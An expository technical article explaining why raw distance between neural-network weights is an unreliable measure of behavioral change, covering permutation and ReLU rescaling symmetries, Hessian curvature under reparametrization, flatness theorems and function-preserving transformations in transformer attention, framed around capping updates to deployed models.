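# Why parameter-space distance is an unreliable measure of behavioral change in neural networks

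## Weights, functions and the distance between two models

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training and every later update change the weights, so an obvious way to measure how much a model has changed is to calculate the distance between its old and new weights. This takes little compute and needs no test inputs, but it doesn't directly measure changes in the model's behavior, which is what the people who depend on it care about.

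Suppose a hospital runs an approved diagnostic model that keeps learning from new cases, and someone proposes to keep it safe by requiring the updated weights to stay within some radius $r$ of the approved ones. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, point out that deployed models need updates as their inputs shift and people discover new vulnerabilities, but that a complete re-evaluation each time may cost too much, take too long or require data that is no longer accessible. Some models may also soon change without an engineer choosing the edit. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describes one that adjusts its own weights after training.

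The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, already has a procedure for planned updates. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it recommends that a manufacturer describe in advance the changes it plans, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. A cap on how far the weights can move would have to replace some of that validation. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) go further and define compliance as distance from a certified region. But they measure that distance using the system's observed state, mostly its behavior, and they concede that in practice it consists of many separate indicators that no one can honestly combine into one number.

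The weight cap gives a single number, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that weights close to the approved ones produce similar behavior, whatever the direction of the update. The second is that the length $r$ is meaningful regardless of how the engineers parameterized the network.

### From weights to a function

The parameters of a network form one long vector, $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_p)$, and the set of all such vectors is the parameter space. Once the architecture (the number of layers and the way they connect) is fixed, each $\theta$ determines a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f_\theta(x)$. Distance in weights is measured between parameter vectors, whereas behavior is a property of the functions they determine. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) state in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that when we take a step in parameter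 space, we hope to control the change in the mapping from inputs to outputs.

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Textbooks usually use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a middle layer's output is called a hidden unit.

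The map from weights to functions is many-to-one. Two settings of the weights are equivalent when they give the same output on every input, and the easiest way to produce a pair is to change the order of the hidden units. Take a network with two of them,

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 1\,\mathrm{relu}(-3x).$$

Listing the two inner weights and then the two outer ones gives $\theta = (1, -3, 2, 1)$. Swapping the two units changes the list to $(-3, 1, 1, 2)$ but only reorders the terms of the sum, so the function stays the same. A layer of ten distinct units has 3,628,800 orderings, all computing the same function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogs many more such transformations, including the rescaling of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which yields infinitely many equivalent settings. It also separates strict equivalence,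 which holds on all inputs, from looser kinds that hold only for the loss or only on some of the data. This distinction matters for safety because two models can agree on every test case and still differ on another input.

### Measuring a change in weights

Let $\theta_0$ be the approved weights, $\theta'$ the updated ones and $\Delta = \theta' - \theta_0$ the difference. A norm turns $\Delta$ into a length. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the maximum norm is the largest single change:

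$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta_p^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\Delta_i|.$$

In large models, the L2 norm and the maximum norm of the same update can differ greatly. If an update shifts each of seven billion weights by 0.001, its maximum norm is 0.001 and its L2 norm is about 84. Capping the L2 norm keeps the new weights within a ball around the approved weights, while capping the maximum norm keeps them within a box. For a single weight matrix $W$, the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the L2 norm of its entries, treated as one vector. Raw parameter distance means any of these norms applied to the weight difference $\Delta$, with no correction for different weights that compute the same function.

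A raw length is hard to interpret without a scale, so researchers often divide it by the length of the starting vector to get the relative displacement, $\|\Delta\|_2 / \|\theta_0\|_2$. In the swapped network above, the difference is $(-4, 4, -1, 1)$, with length about 5.8, and the starting vector has length about 3.9. The relative displacement is therefore about 1.5, even though the network still computes the same function.

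One ratio for a whole network can hide what happens inside it. Consider $f(x) = 1000\,\mathrm{relu}(0.01x)$, and let the inner weight grow from 0.01 to 0.02. Relative displacement is about one part in 100,000, yet the output doubles on every positive input. The per-layer version, which Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, adopt, catches this case. It computes

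$$\frac{\|\Delta W_l\|_F}{\|W_l\|_F}$$

separately for each layer $l$, and for the inner layer here it reads 1, a change of 100 percent.

Changes to successive layers also compound. If a function multiplies its input by two numbers in turn, increasing each number by 10 percent raises the output by 21 percent. With sixteen numbers, the same increase makes the output 4.6 times as large. Bernstein and colleagues derive a bound of this product form for a class of nonlinear networks, and *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives one for deep linear networks. Even a per-layer measure of change therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the network's depth.

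### Loss, slope, curvature and divergence

The other quantities that recur in this subject describe the behavior side, or the link between the two sides.

The loss, $L(\theta)$, is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the desired outputs on a dataset. A language model's loss is high when the model gives low probability to the actual next word. Because the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, equivalent weights have the same loss.

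The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction opposite the gradient.

The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives, and it records how the slopes themselves change. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian supplies the leading estimate of what a small step does:

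$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

The effect of a step in parameter space depends on its direction. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a step of length 0.1 produces a change of 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second, even though the raw distance is the same.

A language model's output is a probability distribution over the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

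$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions is zero exactly when the predictions agree. It isn't a distance in the strict sense, because its value can change when the models are swapped. If one model gives two tokens even odds and another gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with the even-odds model first and 0.37 with the other first. To compare two language models, researchers average the divergence over many positions in some text. The result depends on the text but not on how either model stores its weights.

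### Two errors a distance can make

Two models can be far apart in weights and still behave the same. For example, reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections can move the weights a long way without changing the function the network computes. A rule that caps weight distance can therefore raise a false alarm, blocking a harmless update or a harmless rewriting of the same model.

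The distance can also be small when behavior has changed a great deal, in which case the cap allows an update it should have stopped. For safety, this error is far worse than a false alarm, but the two are linked because an operator who sees too many false alarms will raise $r$, which lets more bad updates through.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far different stages of training moved the weights of openly released language models. A stretch of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, moved the weights of Olmo-3-7B by more than a third of their norm, while behavior drifted slowly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, typically moved weights by a thousandth of their norm or less but changed behavior sharply. A cap on weight movement at one percent of the norm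 would therefore block the pretraining and allow the DPO stages. Blocking the pretraining would not be entirely a false alarm, since slow drift is still a change. But the comparison rules out a single ratio of weight movement to behavioral change across kinds of training.

Depth can produce the second error without any special training. Bernstein and colleagues took networks of 2 and 16 layers that classify handwritten digits and shifted every layer along its gradient by the same fraction of that layer's size. The loss grew roughly exponentially with the fraction in the 16-layer network and rose much less in the 2-layer network.

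Some methods for protecting safety training restrict the direction of an update but not its length. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each update onto directions along which a layer's inputs on harmful prompts barely vary, so the layer's output on those prompts stays nearly the same. A long update in one of these directions can weaken the model's refusals less than a short update in another direction.

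### Symmetry and change of coordinates

"Reparametrization" often refers to two different complaints about weight distance, which Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*.

A symmetry maps $\theta$ to a different point $T(\theta)$ in the same parameter space without changing the function the network computes. Swapping hidden units is one example.

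A change of coordinates relabels the parameter space without changing the model. It pairs each $\theta$ one to one with a new description $\psi = \varphi(\theta)$, and the loss becomes a function of $\psi$ with the same values. For instance, a program might store a positive parameter as itself or as its logarithm. Moving the parameter from 1 to 2 and moving it from 100 to 101 are both steps of length 1 in the original coordinates. In logarithms, the lengths are about 0.69 and 0.01, so a cap of 0.1 on step length would forbid the first step and allow the second.

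Kristiadi and colleagues observe that anyone who measures length in parameter space uses a metric, a rule that assigns a length to each small step, and that inconsistencies arise because people leave the metric unstated and then forget to convert it. Converting the metric along with the coordinates gives both steps length 1 again. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) replies similarly to Dinh and colleagues that flatness belongs to a particular parameter space, so nobody should compare values from two spaces as though they came from one. This is correct, but conversion only preserves the original distance, whether or not that distance had anything to do with behavior. It also doesn't solve the symmetry problem, since the reordered network is still 5.8 units from the original.

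Weight normalization, a common training technique, writes a weight vector as $w = s\,v/\|v\|_2$, with a separate scale $s$ and direction $v$. Dinh and colleagues note that doubling $v$ leaves $w$ unchanged, so this parameterization introduces a symmetry that the plain weights lacked.

The choice of coordinates also matters in practice. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an unrelated task and scored it under four kinds of attack, where lower scores are safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.84. Freezing the 10 percent of weights most relevant to safety lowered the score to 33.95, and freezing half of the weights lowered it to 18.43. They then rotated the coordinates to line up with the model's internal activity on safety examples, and freezing 10 percent in those coordinates lowered the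 score to 14.67. A rotation leaves every L2 length unchanged, so an L2 cap is the same constraint in both coordinate systems. The effect of a rule about individual weights, or of a cap in the maximum norm, depends on which coordinates are used.

### Four responses

One response is to redefine sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when a trained model's weights are perturbed by a limited amount, so that rescaling the weights doesn't change it. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this for linear transformations that preserve the function. Another response is to replace raw distance with one that ignores rescaling, for instance by comparing the products of weights along each path from input to output. Researchers can also measure the outputs directly. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses KL divergence to keep a fine-tuned model's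 confidence close to the original's on the tokens that matter most for safety. Defenders of raw distance still use it, provided that every model is measured from the same starting weights, because an ordinary training run would not normally jump from there to a distant equivalent network.

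## The case that raw parameter distance has no fixed meaning

The main argument against relying on raw parameter distance comes from Dinh and colleagues, who were examining many researchers' belief that a network does well on new data when training ends in a flat minimum, a point from which the loss rises slowly in every direction. They showed how to make a minimum of a ReLU network far sharper without changing the function the network computes, so sharpness alone can't explain how well the network will do on new data.

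The same algebra applies to distance, because sharpness measures how much the loss rises per unit of distance. If rescaling can change that rate a millionfold while the function stays the same, a step of length 0.001 doesn't correspond to any particular change in behavior. Recent papers start from this algebra. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives rescaling and the reordering of hidden units as reasons why raw distance and flatness are hard to interpret. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, add that complexity measures built on weight norms may reflect how a network is parameterized rather than what it predicts.

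### Rescaling a whole layer

The argument rests on a property of ReLU called positive homogeneity. For every positive number $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{relu}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(z).$$

If $z$ is positive, both sides equal $\alpha z$, and otherwise both are zero. A negative $\alpha$ would swap the two cases, so $\alpha$ must be positive.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, multiply every weight in the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide every weight in the second layer by $\alpha$:

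$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(\alpha W_1 x) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_2\,\alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1 x).$$

The output is the same on every input for any positive $\alpha$, so the network's weights lie on an unbounded curve of equivalent weights. In a deeper network, each layer $k$ can have its own factor $\alpha_k$ as long as the factors multiply to 1.

The smallest network of this kind has two weights, $f(x) = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$. With weights $(1, 1)$ it computes $\max(0, x)$. Rescaling by $\alpha = 1000$ gives $(1000, 0.001)$, which computes $0.001 \cdot \max(0, 1000x)$, again $\max(0, x)$. The distance between the two settings is

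$$\sqrt{999^2 + 0.999^2} \approx 999,$$

and a larger $\alpha$ would make it as large as anyone likes. A cap on distance would therefore reject a replacement that changes nothing.

The same pair also shows the more dangerous error, in which a small update causes a large change in behavior. Subtracting 0.001 from the second weight of the first copy gives $(1, 0.999)$ and lowers its slope by 0.1 percent. The same subtraction turns the second copy into $(1000, 0)$, which outputs zero on every input. Both updates have the same length and change the same weight, so a cap of $r = 0.001$ allows both.

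### Rescaling one unit at a time

Nothing forces all the units in a layer to share a factor. *Path-SGD* (2015) had already defined the finer operation, which multiplies the weights into a single unit by a positive number and divides the weights out of it by the same number. Suppose unit $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$, outgoing weights $a_i$ and a bias $b_i$, a constant that the network adds before applying the ReLU. Then for any $s_i > 0$,

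$$\frac{a_i}{s_i}\,\mathrm{relu}(s_i w_i \cdot x + s_i b_i) = a_i\,\mathrm{relu}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Under the rescaling symmetry, a layer of 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 independent scaling factors, one for each unit. Rescaling the whole layer is the special case in which all the factors are equal. A network's orbit is the set of all weight settings reachable from it through function-preserving transformations, including rescaling and reordering units.

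Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, shows that rescaling a unit multiplies the norm of its incoming weights by $s_i$ and divides the norm of its outgoing weights by $s_i$, so the product of the norms stays fixed while their ratio can take any positive value. As a check, Terin trained a network with 20 hidden units and applied 200 random rescalings. The average change in output never exceeded about $10^{-17}$, which is rounding error.

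Zhao and colleagues state the rescaling rule for any activation, including ReLU, that satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c^p\sigma(z)$ for positive $c$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c^p$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of zeroing them, satisfies the condition with $p = 1$. Tanh doesn't satisfy it. Tanh units allow only flipping the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights, which gives isolated equivalent parameter settings rather than a continuous curve of them. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also have continuous families of equivalent parameter settings.

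A classifier's last layer allows another family of weight changes that leave its outputs the same, whatever activation function it uses. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which exponentiates each class's score and divides by the total to get probabilities. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of the final weight matrix shifts every score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. With $K$ classes, the weights move by $\sqrt{K}\,\|v\|_2$, which can be arbitrarily large, but the probabilities don't change. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, used such shifts to test a published flatness-based robustness certificate. On trained image classifiers, a shift multiplied the certificate's curvature term by 100 while the probabilities changed by less than $10^{-13}$.

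Rescaling and reordering don't always account for all the parameter settings that compute the same function. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer they do, according to results that Zhao and colleagues collect, unless two units switch on and off along exactly the same boundary. But a unit $\mathrm{relu}(ax + b)$ with $a = 0$ outputs zero whether $b$ is 0 or $-1$, and no rescaling turns one value of $b$ into the other. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but insufficient, since a measure with that invariance may still change when the same function is rewritten in some other way.

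### How rescaling changes the gradient and the curvature

The two-weight network needs a loss before it has any curvature. Take

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2,$$

which, for positive $w_1$, is half the squared error on a single example with input 1 and target 1. Differentiating once and then twice gives

$$\nabla L = (w_1w_2 - 1)\begin{pmatrix} w_2 \\ w_1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2 - 1 \\ 2w_1w_2 - 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

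The loss is at its minimum wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$, and there the Hessian's off-diagonal entries both equal 1. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. Their product is the determinant, $w_1^2w_2^2 - 1 = 0$, so one of them is zero. The other therefore equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$.

At $(1, 1)$ the top eigenvalue is 2, and at $(1000, 0.001)$ it is about a million. This is why the 0.001 step raises the loss by 0.0000005 in the first copy and by 0.5 in the second, a million times as much.

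The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction $(w_1, -w_2)$, which runs along the curve of equivalent weights. The sharpest direction is perpendicular to it. Dong and Cheng derive the same kind of zero-eigenvalue direction for every hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer. A small step in such a direction changes the weights but, to first order, does not change the output on any input.

The general rule follows from the symmetry alone. Let $T$ be the diagonal matrix that multiplies first-layer weights by $\alpha$ and second-layer weights by $1/\alpha$. Because the function doesn't change, $L(T\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides once, and then again, gives

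$$\nabla L(T\theta) = T^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta), \qquad H(T\theta) = T^{-1} H(\theta)\, T^{-1}.$$

Curvature within the first layer therefore falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$, curvature within the second layer rises by the same factor, and the cross terms between the layers stay the same. In the example, every entry of $H(1,1)$ is 1. With $\alpha = 1000$, the rule gives diagonal entries of $10^{-6}$ and $10^6$, which match the direct calculation. The same equations hold when each unit is rescaled separately, with each unit's own factor in $T$.

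The rule also locates the fault. If a step $\Delta$ in the original network becomes $T\Delta$ in the rescaled one, the factors of $T$ cancel:

$$(T\Delta)^\top H(T\theta)\,(T\Delta) = \Delta^\top H(\theta)\,\Delta.$$

Matched steps $\Delta$ and $T\Delta$ raise the loss by the same amount. For example, subtracting 1 from the second weight of $(1, 1)$ matches subtracting 0.001 from the second weight of $(1000, 0.001)$, and either update leaves a network that outputs zero. The comparison misleads only when both steps are given the same length, because $\|\Delta\|$ and $\|T\Delta\|$ differ. Corrected sharpness measures avoid this problem by rescaling the steps along with the weights.

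### What the flatness theorems prove

Dinh and colleagues apply these rules to several definitions of flatness.

An early definition of a minimum's flatness was the volume of the largest connected region containing it in which the loss stays within some $\epsilon$ of its value at the minimum. A larger volume meant a flatter minimum. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and nonzero weights in both layers, this volume is provably infinite at every minimum, for every $\epsilon$.

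In the two-weight network, when $\epsilon$ is small, the region is a band around the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, where the product stays between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$ with $\delta = \sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The band's width, $2\delta/w_1$, shrinks as $w_1$ grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite. The area between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$ is about $4.6\delta$, and each further tenfold increase in $w_1$ adds the same amount.

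The general proof starts with a small box around the minimum in which the loss stays within $\epsilon$. Rescaling moves this box to other parameter values with the same losses and multiplies its volume by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ differ, the volume grows without limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity or to zero. If they are equal, the volume stays constant, but a large enough $\alpha$ moves the box so far that it no longer overlaps its old position. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all connected through the orbit. In both cases the connected low-loss region has infinite volume, so its volume can't rank minima by robustness, even if some are more robust than others.

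The result for curvature is different. The spectral norm of the Hessian at a minimum is its largest eigenvalue. For any minimum with a nonzero Hessian and any number $M$, some equivalent setting of the weights gives a Hessian with spectral norm at least $M$. This is because the Hessian has some positive diagonal entry $\gamma$, say in the first layer, and rescaling turns it into $\gamma/\alpha^2$, which grows without bound as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero. The same holds for the trace, which at a minimum is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. So if one minimum generalizes better than another, rescaling can make it the sharper of the two without changing how well it generalizes.

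Ignoring a few extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian does not reliably remove the effect of rescaling, because rescaling can inflate many eigenvalues at once. In a deeper network, if the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, rescaling can push at least $r - n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any bound. Dinh and colleagues conjecture that this could make most of the eigenvalues large in thin, deep networks, though they note that bias terms reduce how many eigenvalues rescaling can control.

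A third definition looks for the highest loss within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the minimum. The construction shrinks one layer until its weight vector has length $\epsilon$. The ball then contains a network in which that layer is zero and the output is constant, so the measured sharpness is at least what the best constant output would give. The second weight of $(1000, 0.001)$ is already this small for a ball of radius 0.001. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure by rescaling ReLU layers for a variant that searches only a random subspace of directions.

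Layer rescaling can make the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily large, but it can't reduce it below $2\sqrt{AB}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the traces of the two layers' blocks. The rescaled trace is $A/\alpha^2 + B\alpha^2$. In the example the lower bound is 2, so $(1, 1)$ is already the flattest way to write $\max(0, x)$. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds the same convex dependence on each unit's rescaling factor for networks with one hidden layer that fit their data exactly.

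*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) raises a related objection to Dinh and colleagues. Scaling two layers can't change the ratio between curvatures inside one layer, so some sharp minima will stay sharp in some direction. This is correct when whole layers are scaled. Rescaling unit by unit does change the curvature ratios between units, but not those among a single unit's incoming weights. A low curvature reading is therefore harder to produce by rescaling alone than a high one.

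A function is Lipschitz if a single constant limits how fast it can change anywhere. Dinh and colleagues prove in an appendix that the loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless it is constant, is not Lipschitz in the weights. Suppose two copies of a network that hasn't finished training have weights $(w_1, w_2)$ of $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1000, 0.0009)$, so both have slope 0.9. The gradient of the loss has length 0.13 at the first and 100 at the second, and further rescaling can make it arbitrarily long. The output's sensitivity to the weights is also unbounded, because at input 1 the output changes with $w_2$ at a rate of $w_1$. So no single constant can convert a limit on weight change into a limit on output change across the whole parameter space. An engineer who wants to cap weight changes has to find a constant for the region around the particular weights in use.

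### Norms and relative displacement

Dividing the distance by the size of the weights doesn't give it a fixed meaning, because that size also depends on the parameterization. The vector $(1, 1)$ has length 1.41, and $(1000, 0.001)$ has length 1,000. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same criticism of penalties on weight norms, which take different values on equivalent networks that differ only by a rescaling.

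Dividing by the norm makes the example worse. This is the result of subtracting 0.001 from the second weight of each copy:

| | Starting from (1, 1) | Starting from (1000, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Relative displacement | 0.0007 | 0.000001 |
| Change relative to the second layer | 0.001 | 1 |
| Effect on the function | slope falls by 0.1 percent | output becomes zero |

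The fatal update has the smaller relative displacement, by a factor of about 700, because the large first weight, which the update never touched, inflates the denominator. Relative displacement also depends on which model is the starting point. Going from $(1, 1)$ to $(1000, 0.001)$ gives 706, and going back gives 0.999, although both models compute the same function.

The per-layer ratio from the previous section does better here, because it equals 1 for the fatal update. It also stays the same under shared rescaling, which applies the same function-preserving rescaling to both models being compared, as long as each layer has a single scaling factor. That factor multiplies both the change and the layer's norm, so it cancels.

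Dividing a change by the layer's norm cancels a rescaling factor only when all the layer's units share it. The function $f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$ and has outer weights $(1, 1)$. Setting the second outer weight to zero removes the response to negative inputs and changes the outer layer by 71 percent of its norm. In the original function, multiplying the second unit's inner weight by 1,000 and dividing its outer weight by 1,000 leaves the output the same but makes the outer weights $(1, 0.001)$. Setting the second outer weight to zero then produces the same final function as before, but changes the layer by only 0.1 percent.

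Giving each of the two models a different function-preserving rescaling is a harder test, and the per-layer ratio fails it even in the two-weight network. Going from $(1, 1)$ to $(1000, 0.001)$ changes the first layer by 99,900 percent of its norm but leaves the function unchanged.

### The argument from changes of coordinates

The second argument of Dinh and colleagues concerns changes of coordinates. Let $\theta = g(\eta)$ for some smooth one-to-one map $g$. A model should generalize equally well under either description, but at a minimum the chain rule gives the new Hessian as

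$$H_\eta = J^\top H_\theta\, J,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. (Away from a minimum there is an extra term, which vanishes when the gradient is zero.)

With one parameter, the change of variables $\theta = g(\eta)$ multiplies the curvature at a minimum by the square of the derivative of $g$. Suppose a loss has two minima, at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 100$, each with curvature 1. If we store the logarithm of the parameter instead, so that $\theta = e^\eta$, the curvatures become 1 and 10,000. Curvature therefore gives no parameterization-independent reason to call either minimum flatter. Dinh and colleagues also construct maps that stretch or squeeze a small ball around one chosen minimum and leave everything outside the ball unchanged. These maps can rearrange the flatness ranking of finitely many minima.

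Weight normalization, a technique used in ordinary practice, removes the limit on how flat rescaling can make a minimum, because rescaling its stored direction vector requires no compensating change in another layer. Every minimum is therefore equivalent to others whose nonzero curvatures in the direction vector are arbitrarily large or small. Even the random-subspace measure, which held up under the rescaling of ReLU layers, can be made arbitrarily low in these coordinates.

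This second argument is broader than the first but easier to answer. Kristiadi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the loss is the sum of squared parameters and every parameter is then tripled. The curvature in each direction drops from 2 to 2/9. But a step of 3 in the new coordinates equals a step of 1 in the old ones, so the formula for squared length must gain a factor of 1/9. Dividing the new curvature by that factor restores the original value of 2.

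Dinh and colleagues allow for this when they conclude that a link between geometry and behavior is meaningless unless one first specifies the parameterization. But specifying it doesn't answer the rescaling argument, because $(1, 1)$ and $(1000, 0.001)$ are already in the same parameter space. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries of this kind to future work.

### Existence and training

All of these constructions rescale a network by hand. They prove that the weights $(1000, 0.001)$ exist, but not that any training run would end there. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* trained a small image classifier under sixteen setups, nine times each, and then multiplied layers by random factors between 5 and 25. Afterwards, the ordinary Hessian measures correlated only very weakly with how much worse the networks did on new data than on training data. This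 experiment has the same limit as the constructions, because the experimenters rescaled the networks after training.

Raw distance can be informative when comparing networks produced by training. *Perspective* (2017) warns that symmetries distort the L2 distance, but reports that the distance between pairs of minima correlated with how differently the two networks misclassified examples.

Researchers disagree about where training stops along an orbit, the family of equivalent weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) holds that optimization may converge to any point on it. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random sample of the data, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has infinitely many best solutions, some of them infinitely sharp, but in the limit of very small steps SGD reaches the same sharpness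 wherever it starts. If large networks behaved like that model, extreme rescalings would be rare in practice, which is part of the case for continuing to use raw distance from fixed starting weights.

Equivalent copies stop behaving alike once training resumes. On handwritten digit recognition, *Path-SGD* reports a huge performance gap between SGD started from a balanced network and SGD started from an unbalanced rescaling of it. The two unfinished copies above show how this happens. After one gradient step with a learning rate (the multiplier on the gradient) of 0.1, the slope of $(1, 0.9)$ rises from 0.9 to 0.918, closer to the target of 1, while the slope of $(1000, 0.0009)$ jumps from 0.9 to about 10,000. If a model keeps learning after approval, its place on the orbit therefore matters, even though no test of its current outputs could reveal it.

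How much the open question matters depends on what the distance is for. A researcher who only wants a rough description of typical training runs may only need extreme rescalings to be rare. For a certificate, Opazo argues that how often training produces large displacements is a separate empirical question, and that no answer to it would fix a guarantee that changes when the function doesn't. Opazo adds that a certificate that depends on the parameterization can still be valid if someone computes it for the exact weights in use. For example, a valid radius for keeping the slope of the two-weight network within 0.1 percent would be about 0.0007 around $(1, 1)$ and about 0.000001 around $(1000, 0.001)$.

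## Function-preserving changes in transformers

A ReLU layer has one free scaling factor for each hidden unit. Transformers have much more freedom because they often multiply by two weight matrices in succession with no nonlinear function in between. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two matrices leaves their product unchanged.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, initially taken from an embedding matrix. Each block of the network then adds two updates to the vector, one from an attention layer and one from a small feedforward network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, an output matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token. Llama-2-7B, an openly released model used in experiments below, has 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

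### Attention

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each one contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. A token's vector $x$, written as a row, gives a query $xW_Q$, a key $xW_K$ and a value $xW_V$. The head scores how relevant token $n$ is to token $m$ by multiplying the query of $m$ by the key of $n$:

$$s_{mn} = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)^\top = x_m\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_n^\top.$$

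The head turns the scores into weights with a softmax, averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix, $W_O$.

The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-\top}$ (where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse), and the product stays the same:

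$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

For example, take

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrices are

$$W_QM = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_KM^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

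and both pairs have the product

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first token is $(1, 0)$ and the second is $(0, 1)$, the original query $(1, 2)$ and key $(1, 1)$ give a score of 3, and so do the new query $(4, 3)$ and key $(0, 1)$. The weights have moved by about 3.6, or 1.2 times their original norm of 3, but the head still computes the same function.

As in ReLU networks, a small update can also have a large effect, which is the more dangerous error. Multiplying the query weights by 1,000 and dividing the key weights by 1,000 leaves every score unchanged. After this rescaling, however, adding 0.001 to the top-left key weight raises the first token's score with itself from 1 to 2, while the same addition to the original key matrix raises it from 1 to 1.001.

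The value and output matrices also appear only as a product, $W_VW_O$, so another invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the result. The heads can be reordered too, because the layer sums their outputs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem that these are the only equivalences within a single attention layer, except for a negligible set of weights.

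### What rotary encoding and grouped-query attention remove

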